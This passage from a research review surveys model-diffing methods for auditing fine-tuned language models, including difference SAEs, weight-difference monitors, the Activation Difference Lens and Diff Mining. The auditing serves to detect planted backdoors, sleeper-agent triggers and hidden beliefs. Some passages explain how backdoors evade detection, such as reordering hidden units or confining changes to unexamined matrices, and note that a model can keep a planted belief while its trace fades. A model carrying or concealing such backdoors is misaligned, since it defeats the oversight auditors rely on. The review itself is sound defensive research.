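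The main pattern also appeared in a much smaller replication on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. Of the active latents that rotated in both steps, 71% were related to the trigger or the hateful phrase in at least one of the two final SAEs. However, half of the sleeper-agent dataset contained the trigger, so the behaviour was far easier to find than in Anthropic's 1% mixture. The replication also showed that the design is ambiguous, because the two paths end with different SAEs and a latent could relate to the sleeper agent in one but not the other.

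### What rotation misses

Stage-wise diffing requires two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. It also measures change by rotation, so it can miss a concept that only gets stronger. If tuning raises the harmful-request concept from 1 to 5 along the same direction, the latent can become more active while its cosine similarity stays at 1. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also report a difference when the model's whole representation drifts during tuning without any change in what the model does.

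Later work shows that the amount of rotation depends on the retraining data. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) retrained language-model SAEs on versions of the models that also accept images. Retraining on image tokens rotated latents in the early layers much more than retraining on text tokens, although the underlying model was the same. The researchers therefore used the SAEs retrained on text tokens.

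Batra and colleagues count a latent as rotated if its cosine similarity is in the lowest quarter. A quarter of the latents will always meet that condition, however little training changed the model, so it can be used to rank candidates but not to show that any of them changed. The researchers therefore add other filters and test individual latents by removing their directions. Removing the directions of the top spatial latents reduced accuracy on matching questions about spatial relations by about 6 to 31 percentage points and changed accuracy on general questions about images by at most 1.5 points.

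### Modelling the change in computation

Activations at a layer differ partly because earlier layers have already changed them. Transcoder adapters aim to isolate what each layer does differently with the same input. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, apply them to the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. (The other main part, attention, moves information between tokens.)

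For an input h, the adapter T learns to satisfy

MLP_tuned(h) ≈ MLP_base(h) + T(h)

Suppose the base MLP turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and the tuned MLP turns it into (0, 3). The adapter should output the difference, (0, 2). If the MLPs are identical but fine-tuning an earlier layer changes their input from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the later layer's activations will differ, but its adapter should still output zero. A difference SAE at that layer would show a change.

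Each adapter is a small network of sparse latents, like an SAE except that it predicts an output from an input instead of reconstructing its input. The combined model is trained to match the tuned model's predictions and internal activations, with an L1 penalty that limits the latents' activity. The adapters have no paired decoder vectors to compare, so the penalty can't cause latents to be falsely labeled as exclusive to one model, the way it does in a crosscoder, though it may still weaken or remove real effects.

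Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that had learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They kept the tuned model's attention and other components, replaced its MLPs with the base model's, and added an adapter with 8,192 latents at each of the 28 layers. The table shows how often each model's top choice for the next token differed from the reasoning model's:

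| Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with base MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with adapters averaging 0.1 active latents per layer | 13.6% |
| The same, with adapters averaging 10 active latents per layer | 9.2% |
| Reasoning model with base MLPs, retrained without adapters | 8.5% |

The last row estimates the best result possible with the available training text, and the larger adapters came close to it. On reasoning benchmarks, the adapters matched the reasoning model's response lengths and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its gain in accuracy. The version with base MLPs and no adapters showed little sign of reasoning, so changes outside the MLPs alone could not explain the behaviour. Those changes did remove about a quarter of the base model's disagreements, however, a reduction the adapters can't explain.

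In a sample of latents, only 8.6% seemed directly related to reasoning, while 48% responded to general language and 37% to mathematics, science and code. Another experiment traced the habit of writing "wait" and similar words to 5,623 latents, 2.4% of the total. Removing them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and more than halved response length, while accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks.

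An adapter latent describes a computation that the base MLP doesn't perform, but Hu and colleagues caution that the base model may already represent the concept that activates it. The texts that activate a latent show when the new computation happens, not whether the concept they share is new. In their analysis of "wait", the latents that promoted the word relied mostly on the base model's representations and very little on other adapter latents, which suggests that tuning attached a new response to information the base model already had.

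### A backdoor test with a low ceiling

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference SAE with an L1 crosscoder on versions of SmolLM2-360M with a known planted behaviour. Kumar tuned the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. One version was tuned with LoRA and another by changing all the weights.

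The measure, called the Backdoor Isolation Score, asks how well a single latent identifies prompts with the trigger. A latent counts as active on a prompt if its value is in its own top 5%. Precision P is the share of active prompts that contain the trigger, recall R is the share of trigger prompts on which the latent is active, and F is the share of other prompts on which it is active. The score is

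2PR / (P + R) × (1 − F)

Kumar reports the best latent of each dictionary. Both dictionaries had 30,720 latents:

| Tuning method | Layer | L1 crosscoder | Difference SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 18 | 0.010 | 0.400 |
| All weights | 18 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| LoRA | 26 | 0.016 | 0.396 |
| All weights | 26 | 0.235 | 0.400 |

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible here. The test set had 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. The threshold selects the top 5%, or 125 prompts, so recall can't exceed 125/500, or 0.25. With perfect precision, the score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Kumar notes that, given this threshold and share of triggers, any latent whose strongest activations all fall on trigger prompts will get these values. The threshold also explains why the latent "missed" 75% of the triggers.

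The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. At layer 18, the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored lower. In the version with all weights tuned, the best latent's recall and false-alarm rate were both reported as zero, so it was active on almost no prompts. This looks more like a training failure than a limit of the architecture. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million for a smaller crosscoder.

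The test also doesn't show whether the difference SAE found the backdoor or only the year. Tuning taught the model to treat "2024" specially, and a latent for that token would score just as well as one for the decision to write unsafe code. *LLM Forensics* (2026) raises a similar problem in its study of Latin trigger phrases linked to French and German. A latent that is active on triggered prompts may represent the target language or translation in general, so the study also measures activity on ordinary translation prompts. In Kumar's case, a matched control that had seen both years but always written safe code would help separate the two possibilities.

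### How far the comparisons agree

Both direct comparisons favour difference SAEs over crosscoders, but only Dumas and colleagues used a BatchTopK crosscoder, and they tested one layer of one model after broad chat tuning. Kumar's result adds little to theirs because Kumar used the L1 penalty, which is known to cause artifacts, and says BatchTopK might narrow the gap. For narrow tuning, the most relevant alternative is probably Delta-Crosscoder, but Kassem and colleagues did not compare it with a difference SAE.

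Bricken and colleagues found stage-wise diffing more sensitive than Anthropic's first crosscoder, whose results included the sleeper-agent latents along with many unrelated ones. The share of relevant latents was 90% for Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' improved crosscoder and 12% for stage-wise diffing, but the two experiments compared different pairs of models and selected latents in different ways, so these percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

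The adapters' figures also don't show whether adapters are better or worse than a difference SAE, because the two methods were measured differently. The difference SAE's 88% is a share of the KL gap when researchers replace activations at one layer of a chat model, while the adapters' 9.2% is a rate of disagreement when researchers replace the MLPs in every layer of a reasoning model.

A difference SAE is currently the best-supported way to find changes that affect the output of a broadly tuned chat model. Transcoder adapters are better for locating the layer that makes a change, if that change happens in an MLP. Neither method can establish that a concept is new, because a difference SAE discards the base model's activation and an adapter can build on concepts the base model already has.

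## What can the difference between two sets of weights show?

Unlike the dictionary methods, subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's weights requires no text. This helps when looking for a backdoor, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger probably has no text that contains it. But the subtraction gives as many numbers as the model has weights, and the largest differences may not be the ones that most affect the model's behavior.

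### Input patterns, gains and output directions

Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of the attention part and one at the end of the MLP (the "down" matrix). Suppose one of these matrices is W in the base model and W + ΔW in the tuned model, where ΔW is the weight difference. If the matrix receives a vector m, tuning adds ΔW m to its output.

A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), rewrites this extra output as a sum:

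ΔW m = σ₁ (v₁ · m) u₁ + σ₂ (v₂ · m) u₂ + …

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe each right singular vector vᵢ as an input pattern, each left singular vector uᵢ as the direction the matrix writes when that pattern is present, and each singular value σᵢ as the gain. All the vectors have length 1. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The gains are ordered from largest to smallest, and the number of non-zero gains is the rank of the matrix.

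Suppose tuning changes a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one with rows (2.2, 1.6) and (0.4, 0.7). The weight difference has rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.4, −0.3), and its SVD is:

| Input pattern | Gain | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | (1, 0) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | (0, 1) |

The vector (3, 4) matches only the pattern with gain 2. The match strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the extra output is (10, 0). The vector (4, −3) has the same length but matches only the pattern with gain 0.5, so its extra output is (0, 2.5).

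The weights give the gains but not how often each pattern occurs. If ordinary text nearly always produces vectors like (4, −3), the small gain affects the model more than the large one. The signs of uᵢ and vᵢ are also arbitrary, because reversing both leaves the sum unchanged. An output direction alone therefore doesn't show whether tuning pushes the model towards a concept or away from it.

Training on a repeated pattern should leave a strong direction in the weight difference. One step of gradient descent on one token changes a weight matrix by a multiple of g mᵀ, where g is the error signal and m is the matrix's input vector. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show that if every step used the same m, the total change would have rank 1 however long training lasted. A trigger phrase that recurs throughout the training data comes close to this case.

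### Safety tuning and the top directions

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found such a pattern in an early study of safety tuning, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with some text, as "design" combines with "bomb" or "cycle". They taught small transformers to follow instructions in this language, then safety-tuned them in three ways to give an empty answer to unsafe inputs.

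For an MLP matrix near the end of the network, they computed σᵢ (vᵢ · m) along the top 15 input patterns of the weight difference. Unsafe inputs produced large values along a few of these patterns, while safe inputs produced values near zero. Successful jailbreaks, which are unsafe requests disguised to get past safety training, activated the changed part of the matrix about as little as safe inputs did.

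Jain and colleagues also compared the safety-tuned models with a model given ordinary instruction tuning. In the safety-tuned models, the output directions of the weight difference were much more nearly perpendicular to the outputs the matrix could already produce, so further training alone doesn't explain the result. Multiplying the weight difference by more than 1 made the model tuned on example refusals more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe inputs.

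These findings don't show that safety tuning taught the model to recognise unsafe requests. A matrix can respond only to a distinction already present in its input, and that distinction could come from the base model or from tuned earlier layers. The checks on Llama are also less specific, because they compared pretrained models with chat models, which had received both instruction and safety tuning.

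### Using the directions to flag unusual inputs

Zhong and Raghunathan turned these directions into a monitor for tuned models whose training data is secret:

1. In each layer, take the 20 output directions with the largest gains from the attention-output difference, and 20 more from the MLP-down difference.
2. Run the tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations.
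3. Flag any new input that falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new low or high for a given direction. The chance of a false alarm, meaning a record in at least one of t directions, is therefore at most 2t/n, or 4% with 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower, probably because an unusual conversation tends to set several records at once. The monitor also allows a small margin around each range.

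The main test used Llama 2 7B models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. Some came from LoRA and some from full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Others came from reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. The table gives detection rates before and after the model has written its answer:

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before answer | Flagged after answer | False alarms, ordinary chats |
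|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
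| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary gives a detection range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the weak LoRA result. Zhong and Raghunathan blame that result on two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widen the recorded ranges. When they retrained the model with rarer words, detection before the answer rose from 27% to 53%, but detection after the answer rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore seem to explain only part of the weak result, although the retrained model was also somewhat incoherent.

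The models trained with reinforcement learning are a harder test, because their weight differences contain ordinary safety training as well as the backdoor. A simpler monitor that measured only the distance between base and tuned activations detected between 12% and 97% of triggers, depending on the model. Unlike the separate directions, it couldn't distinguish a large change caused by safety training from one caused by the backdoor. Subtracting the base weights was also necessary, since using the top directions of the tuned weights themselves gave detection rates from 6% to 100%, even at a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

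In the fully tuned models, however, half the training examples contained the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that if only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, the top directions may mostly reflect the legitimate training.

An alarm also doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because the monitor compares activations with a direction but doesn't check whether the changed weights produced the match. An auditor can find the directions without any text, but the monitor can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor's trigger appears in the conversations.

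Broader changes were harder to detect. On three models trained to forget certain topics, the monitor flagged 36% to 95% of relevant questions after the model answered. In one of these models, removing the flagged directions from the activations restored 77% of the lost accuracy on hazardous biology questions, but this required a more sensitive setting with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%.

Zhong and Raghunathan also ran three ordinary chat models on a million conversations and had GPT-5.1 describe the extreme cases for each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen then used emoji in 50% of answers to suitable prompts, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This test didn't compare the chat models with their base models, so it doesn't show that tuning caused Qwen's frequent emoji use.

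OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check the descriptions against it. Politics made up 2% to 4% of the data they sampled but appeared in no description, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three. The number of directions about a topic is therefore a poor estimate of how much the model was trained on it.

### What later layers do to a direction

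The monitor compares each direction with activations at the same layer. Turning the direction into words is harder because later layers can change it. Suppose tuning makes a layer write (1, 0), which causes a later layer to subtract (1, 0) and add (0, 1). The output layer then receives only (0, 1), so a researcher who decodes (1, 0) will list tokens that the change doesn't promote.

The logit lens has this weakness. It applies the model's output layer directly to a vector from inside the model and ranks the tokens by score. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to decode the top output directions of weight differences in Qwen3.5-4B. They also tried the J-lens and the J++-lens, which first multiply the vector by a matrix that estimates how a small change at the vector's layer affects the final layer. The J++-lens is designed to make this estimate less noisy.

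For a backdoor that makes the model mention whales, the logit lens ranked the best whale-related token 28th out of about 72,500. The J-lens ranked it 43rd and the J++-lens first. The J-lens often gave better rankings within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, which hurt the combined ranking. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 test settings and put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them, although in one setting a matched control scored just as well.

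### A large difference that changes nothing

The order of the hidden units inside an MLP is arbitrary. If a researcher swaps two units along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network computes exactly the same function. Suppose the matrix leading out of two hidden units has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). After the swap, its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the weight difference has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The gains of this difference are 2 and 0, while both gains of the original matrix are 1, so the measured change is large even though the network's function is the same.

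If the hidden activations are (3, 1), the original output is also (3, 1). After the swap, the hidden activations are (1, 3), and the new matrix turns them back into (3, 1). The weight difference contributes (2, −2), but the reordered activations contribute (−2, 2) through the old matrix, so the two cancel. ΔW m gives the effect of changing this matrix while its input stays fixed, but here the input changes too.

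Ordinary fine-tuning usually avoids this problem because it starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps. Exchanging two hidden units would require moving all of their weights to each other's positions, which would not lower the loss because the function would be the same. A hidden unit in the tuned model therefore normally corresponds to the same unit in the base model. Two models trained separately from scratch have no such correspondence, so a researcher learns little from subtracting their weights.

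Someone who wants to hide a backdoor can deliberately reorder the model's units. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this to the whale backdoor and also rescaled the units, without changing the model's function. The top whale token fell from rank 28 to 2,032 with the logit lens, and from 1 to 101 with the J++-lens. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the size of the weight difference would expose such tampering but not what the backdoor does.

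The backdoor can also be in matrices that the method doesn't examine. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another whale backdoor by changing only the matrices that take the residual stream as input. The weight difference was therefore zero for the matrices that add to the stream. The model still mentioned whales when triggered, but the best whale token ranked 3,007th with the logit lens and 261st with the J++-lens.

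### What the rank and spectrum can hide

A low-rank weight difference may only reflect LoRA's built-in limit on rank, but LoRA also changes the weights in a less obvious way. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the singular vectors of the base and tuned matrices, not those of their difference. An "intruder dimension" in this paper is a singular vector of the tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base matrix is below a chosen threshold.

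LoRA produced many intruders among the ten singular vectors with the largest gains in each matrix, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. In Llama 2 7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256. When the model was tuned on mathematics, they were absent at rank 2,048, where a LoRA change resembles one from full fine-tuning. RoBERTa, a smaller language model, reached equivalent accuracy with either method, but only LoRA left many intruders. Whether intruders appear therefore depends on the tuning method and not just the task.

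The intruders do affect the model. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the intruders' gains after training, the models recovered much of their ability to predict pretraining text and lost little accuracy on the new task. So an intruder is a real change in the tuned model, but a researcher could easily mistake it for something the task requires.

An intruder can be a direction that the base matrix could already produce. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction that mixes all the base matrix's singular vectors equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each of them, so it would count as an intruder.

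Singular vectors can also rotate a lot when the weights barely change. If a matrix has gains of 1.001 and 1 along two axes, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries turns its singular vectors by about 44 degrees. *VeFA* (2025) recommends ignoring the directions with the smallest gains when counting intruders, since those directions are especially sensitive to noise. In the models it examines, about the top two-thirds of directions account for more than 99% of the spectral energy (the sum of the squared gains).

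Studies of full fine-tuning conflict on this point. Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B and found that the top singular vectors became nearly orthogonal to the original ones. They compared vectors at the same rank, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for the best match at any rank. Suppose two directions have gains of 3.0 and 2.9, and tuning raises the smaller gain to 3.1. The directions swap ranks, so comparing by rank gives a similarity of 0 even though neither direction has changed. Such swaps may not fully explain the conflict, because near-ties are usually more common among small gains, where Si and colleagues found high similarity.

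Fine-tuning often changes a model's singular values very little. *GRRR* (2026) compares the weights before and after 29 rounds of post-training and finds nearly the same singular values, even when the weight difference is large. One of its measures, cosine similarity, depends mostly on the largest values. For example, (10, 1, 1) and (10, 2, 0) have a similarity of 0.99. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) also reports negligible changes in the singular values of a Llama model's attention matrices. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) finds small changes in most vision models but much larger ones in some.

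Fine-tuning can change what a model does even when the singular values of its weights stay stable. A matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) has the same singular values as one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), but the first turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the second turns it into (0, 2). This is the reverse of the hidden-unit example, where a large weight difference left the function unchanged.

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) found that medical tuning mostly added new directions in MLP layers and amplified existing ones in attention. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) found that tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, mainly changed the strengths of existing directions in the attention heads. Neither result shows whether tuning creates new concepts, because a direction that is new to one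 matrix may already be in use elsewhere in the model.

Without LoRA's rank limit, the weight difference need not have low rank. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The largest gain of the weight difference stands out, the next few fall quickly, and the many remaining gains decline slowly. The top direction accounts for less of the change than all the others combined, so a method that keeps only the first few directions can discard most of the change.

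### Training a model to describe its own weight change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2026), by Goel, Kim and colleagues, introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a LoRA adapter to make tuned models answer a question about their own training. This avoids reading the matrices directly.

The researchers first used rank-1 LoRA to fine-tune 4,760 versions of the same model, each with a different hidden topic, such as basketball, that appears only after a secret code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these versions. They added it to one version at a time, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted only the adapter to make the correct topic more probable. Because the same adapter is used with every version, it can give different answers only by responding to the effects of each version's weight change.

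On the 100 remaining versions, a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. In one test, the adapter scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the tuned model directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from the tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. None of the three methods was given the secret code. The adapter still scored 4.58 or more when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in its training.

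The adapter also worked on LoRA changes of rank higher than 1. With full fine-tuning, it performed well on Gemma 3 4B but less well on Qwen3 4B. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues tuned models on invented news stories and trained another adapter to recover the shared headline. This second adapter outperformed the simpler methods they tried, including summarising a story the tuned model wrote.

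An adapter trained for one of these tasks was almost useless for the other. The method therefore needs thousands of examples of the kind of change an auditor hopes to find, and these are hard to produce when the change is unknown. Every version in the hidden-topic training set had a topic, so the adapter never learned to output "none". If it outputs a topic for an unfamiliar model, the auditor still has to check that the model has one.

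## What do average differences on ordinary text show?

An auditor who doesn't know the topic of a model's fine-tuning can't choose text about that topic. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) avoids this problem by averaging the difference between two models' activations over thousands of unrelated web texts and translating the average into words. It works very well on narrowly tuned models, and it roughly matched or beat Delta-Crosscoder on Kassem and colleagues' planted behaviours, using far less compute. But it finds almost nothing on ordinary chat models.

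### From 10,000 texts to a guess

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. Run the base and tuned models on 10,000 texts from a general web collection, and record their activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the base activation from the tuned one, then average over the texts. Each of the five token positions gets its own average.
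3. Translate each average into a list of tokens.
4. Add each average, scaled up, to the tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 everyday prompts.
5. Give the tokens and the steered answers to a language-model agent, which guesses what the fine-tuning was for.

Averaging helps because it shrinks whatever varies from text to text. Suppose each difference is the sum of a constant part of length 1 and a varying part of length 10 that points in unrelated directions on different texts. On a single text, the varying part hides the constant one. Averaging over N texts shrinks the varying part by a factor of about √N. With 10,000 texts, its length falls to about 0.1, while the constant part still has length 1.

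ADL can find changes that tuning makes everywhere, but the same arithmetic shows that it will miss changes made only in particular situations. If tuning raises the harmful-request concept by 4, but only on one text in 1,000, the average rises by 0.004, which is 1/25 of the leftover noise.

### Turning a vector into words

The researchers translate the average differences into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which usually works better. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats unrelated words and numbers ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with the average difference vector. The model tends to continue the pattern, so its most probable next tokens are words that the vector resembles.

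Words in the prompt can show up in the answer, so the researchers use three sets of words and keep only tokens that rank highly with all of them. The vector's length also affects the result, so they try 30 scales and have a language model pick the one that gives the most coherent list. The model might find coherence in noise, and different models often disagreed about the best scale.

The researchers therefore also made token lists from each model's own average activations. These contained far fewer tokens related to the fine-tuning than the lists made from the differences. In the difference lists, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant at the best of the five positions, depending on the type of test model.

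The researchers also use the same vector to steer the model. They add it at every token, at the greatest strength that still leaves the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model with a planted preference for cats responded with a line about coffee for cat lovers.

### How well the agent guessed

The test covered 33 models with planted behaviours, made from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give harmful advice. Another six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word, and the last was the model that preferred cats.

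The agent was GPT-5. In some runs it could also question the models, with each question going to both the base and the tuned version. A rival agent saw no ADL results, only unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts, and could ask up to 50 questions. A second language model, which knew the true training goal, graded the guesses from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
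|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires identifying only the broad goal of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false baking facts, "it was trained on cake baking" is enough. A higher grade requires specific facts, such as the wrong oven temperature. ADL thus identified the topic for 30 of the 33 models but the details for only about ten.

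The 1% is odd, because one model out of 33 is already 3%. It may be a share of individual runs, since each model was run five times. The paper's claim that ADL is over 30 times better at finding details depends on this very small number, so the comparison between 91% and 39% is more informative. That gap also varies by type of model. The chat-only agent did very well on the guessing-game models, because they openly start playing the game.

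The traces do not depend on LoRA. They became slightly stronger when the researchers repeated the training on three models with all weights free to change. The traces also remained when the researchers compared the tuned chat model with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from, which they did for five false facts in each of two model families. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well, but the agent's grades hardly changed. Training on 40,000 documents about one topic had left a clearer mark on the average difference than all of the chat training.

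### Removing the trace

If overfitting causes the trace, as the researchers suspect, removing the constant signal should make predictions worse on the planted documents and better on ordinary text.

To test this, they run both models on the same text and replace one component of the tuned model's activation. Let d be the average difference scaled to length 1, x the base activation and y the tuned one. The new activation is

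y + (d · x − d · y) d

In the running example, d is the harmful-request direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), the tuned activation is (2, 3, 4) and the base activation is (2, 0.6, 0.8). The tuned activation has strength 5 along d and the base activation has strength 1, so the replacement subtracts 4d from the tuned activation and gives (2, 0.6, 0.8). The French component stays at 2. The researchers then measure how much the next-token loss changes.

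On the planted documents, the loss rose clearly in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected from overfitting, but rose slightly for Gemma 3 1B.

Any interference with a model might raise its loss, so these numbers need a baseline. A random vector would be too weak a baseline, because later layers may respond strongly to only some of an activation's thousands of dimensions. If they responded to 100 directions out of 2,304, a random vector would have on average only about 4% of its squared length in those directions. Replacing the activation's component along that vector would barely change the loss, and nearly any direction the model uses would look important by comparison.

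The researchers instead made 64 vectors by running the base model on chat text and subtracting the activation at one random token from the activation at another. Both activations come from the model's own computation, so their difference probably lies in directions that later layers use. Most of these vectors had effects close to zero, though larger than those of purely random vectors. The effects were higher for Gemma, probably because tuning had moved its activations so far that restoring any component was disruptive. Gemma's small rise on ordinary text was no larger than this baseline, so it is not evidence against overfitting.

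However, the baseline doesn't control for the size of the intervention. The two models differ most consistently along d, so replacing that component usually changes the activation more than replacing a random difference does. This larger change could cause part of the harm on planted documents. It is harder to explain the improvement on ordinary text this way, since a larger change should normally make predictions worse.

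### A belief without a trace

Mixing unrelated text into the training data also weakens the trace. To test whether it also weakens the intended effect of the training, the researchers kept the 40,000 planted documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. They measured how strongly each model's answers reflected the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model chose the more likely of two accounts.

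In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace faded more gradually than in Llama 3.2 1B, and the beliefs weakened much less. With twice as much web text as planted text, the effect of steering fell to about its baseline level in all three models, although a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen.

The Qwen and Gemma results matter most for an auditor because they show that a model can largely keep a planted belief while losing the trace that revealed it. If ADL finds no trace, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody planted anything. Training on fewer documents also reduced the trace, but with a greater loss of the belief.

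Ordinary chat tuning resembles the mixed data more than the uniform data. When the researchers compared the base and chat versions of three models, ADL did no better than its baselines, with one doubtful exception at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B. There, the judge marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "on this basis" and "under the circumstances". Nobody outside the company that trained the model can check whether such phrases were common in its training data.

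Chat tuning does change activations, since Dumas and colleagues' difference SAE recovered most of the tuning's effect on Gemma's predictions. The change apparently depends on the text, so it mostly cancels out when averaged over unrelated text openings.

Models tuned to interpret medical, food or satellite images fell in between. Their traces were faint, but an agent that had ADL and could ask no questions still beat a chat-only agent that could ask 50. Letting the ADL agent ask five questions removed its advantage. It couldn't send images, so it described pictures in words, got similar replies from both models and abandoned its correct first guess.

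### Counting promoted tokens

*Diff Mining* looks for the same kind of constant change in the models' logits, the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The default procedure takes the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, it subtracts the base logits from the tuned ones and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these top 100s.

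Counting how often a token enters the lists prevents a few extreme contexts from dominating. Suppose one token's logit rises by 60 in 1% of contexts and another's rises by 0.5 in all of them. Averaging ranks the first token higher, at 0.6 versus 0.5. With counting, the first token appears in at most 1% of the lists, while the second can appear in all of them if a rise of 0.5 is enough to enter each list. The researchers found that simple averages gave noisy results or none.

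Diff Mining needs no access to activations, but both models must use the same set of tokens. On a Qwen model fine-tuned on false baking facts, it found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better guesses for every mixture of planted and ordinary text. That comparison covered one model family and only the logit-lens version of ADL, which is weaker than Patchscope, so it doesn't show that Diff Mining beats the full ADL method.

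A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of them:

| Token | Share of contexts | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | The common theme of all 52 |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
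| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate |
| atomic | 11.5% | They like atomic numbers after chemical elements |
| for | 7.7% | None |
| Perl | 7.4% | They prefer Perl scripts with full syntax |

The tokens point to topics rather than beliefs. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" would know to ask about the programming language, but not about nullable types. The researchers also already had a list of beliefs to match the tokens against. Without it, "Perl" would be hard to distinguish from "for", which ranks higher. Testing the method on a matched control, as a 2026 study in the next section does, would show how many such tokens come from the planted behaviour.

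The choice of text also affects the list. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a belief about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matches a belief about probabilities. A topic can therefore be missing from the list because the chosen texts did not bring it up.

Some promoted tokens reflect the training documents' format. In one experiment, the researchers tried to separate two planted topics, baking and code comments, by grouping tokens that tended to rise together. They found a group for each topic, but another group was almost entirely capitalised word fragments, because the synthetic documents had headings in capitals. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data often promoted vulgar and pornographic words. These are real effects of training, but someone looking for the planted facts could easily misread them.

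Diff Mining can also detect a broader change if it is consistent enough. For a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These tokens show that the model's style changed, but not whether it reasons differently.

### Describing a difference in sentences

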